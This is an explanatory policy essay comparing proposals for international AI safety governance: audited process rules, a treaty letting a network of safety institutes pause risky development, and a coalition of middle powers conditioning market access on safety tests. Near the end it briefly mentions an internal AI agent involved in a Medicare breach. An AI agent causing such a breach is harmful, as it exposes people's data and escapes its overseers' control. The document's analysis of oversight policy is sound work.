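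Process rules would bind developers, and independent auditors would check compliance. Poorer countries would need help to train their own auditors. The rules' main weakness is that a company can follow every step and still produce a dangerous model. Audits of declared sites would also miss secret ones, although a project with tens of thousands of chips would be hard to hide completely. Process rules are still worth having because several of the 2026 incidents involved tests with faulty controls, a kind of mistake that auditors can find.

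### A treaty with a power to pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty. Developers could work freely below a computing threshold. Above it, auditors would examine the model, the company's protection against theft and how the company makes decisions. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

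This design intrudes on sovereignty only when there is evidence of serious danger, so it would never affect most countries and companies. But when it did apply, the intrusion would be large, because officials from several countries could halt an American or Chinese project worth billions of dollars, perhaps on the basis of tests that experts still find hard to interpret. Neither government is likely to give foreigners that power soon.

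Under one compromise, the network would declare that a model had failed, and a treaty would oblige the home government to order the pause. Foreign officials would provide the evidence, while the decision would remain national. A government could refuse, but it would publicly break the treaty and give its rivals a reason to resume their own work. Those consequences might not deter a government that expects to gain enough from continuing.

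Today's network of safety institutes could not easily take on this role. Its members cooperate partly because membership commits them to nothing. If its reports could stop a project, governments might send lawyers instead of engineers, and companies might stop inviting testers. Creating a separate body and letting the present network go on developing tests would be safer.

In later work, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) concluded that it was too soon to tell which of three approaches was most feasible: limiting the spread of dangerous AI, relying on verification, or giving an international body a monopoly on the most advanced development. They also found that several policies would be valuable under all three, so governments can start on those before choosing an approach.

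### Market access set by middle powers

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed in October 2026 that countries other than the United States and China should act together. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU would open their combined markets only to companies that met common safety requirements, including tests before release and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and jointly fund research and monitor incidents.

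Countries have more influence over a developer when they act as a group. Suppose the tests and audits would cost a developer $100 million a year, and six countries each bring it $30 million a year in profit. Any country that imposed the rules by itself would lose the developer, but together the six bring it $180 million. If two countries left the group, the other four would still have enough influence, since they bring in $120 million. If a third left, only $90 million would remain, and the developer would do better to withdraw from those markets than to comply.

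Each member would have a reason to drop out, because it could still benefit from safer models as long as the others stayed in. The United States could make dropping out more tempting. In August 2025 Trump threatened higher tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American companies. India, Japan and South Korea have also signed the San Francisco Declaration, so they would be putting pressure on the partner they rely on for secure AI supplies.

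Including the EU would make the group much harder to intimidate, since the EU already enforces its own rules on foreign developers. Punishing countries that merely copied those rules would also be harder to justify. More than 30 political leaders had endorsed the appeal for an international agency by the time LaForge and Orr wrote, but signing an appeal is much easier than giving up a popular product.

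A group of middle powers could also repeat the mistake that poorer countries complain about. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes this criticism of a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for rules built around a closed group of states. It argues that such a system would struggle to achieve verification or legitimacy, and that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their governments belonged to the group.

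The middle powers could partly answer this objection by admitting any country that accepts the standards and paying for poorer members to help write them. They would still have no inspectors in China or the United States, and rules tied to sales would not cover military projects or internal agents like the one in the Medicare breach. LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to agree on a safety agenda and red lines in time for the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027.
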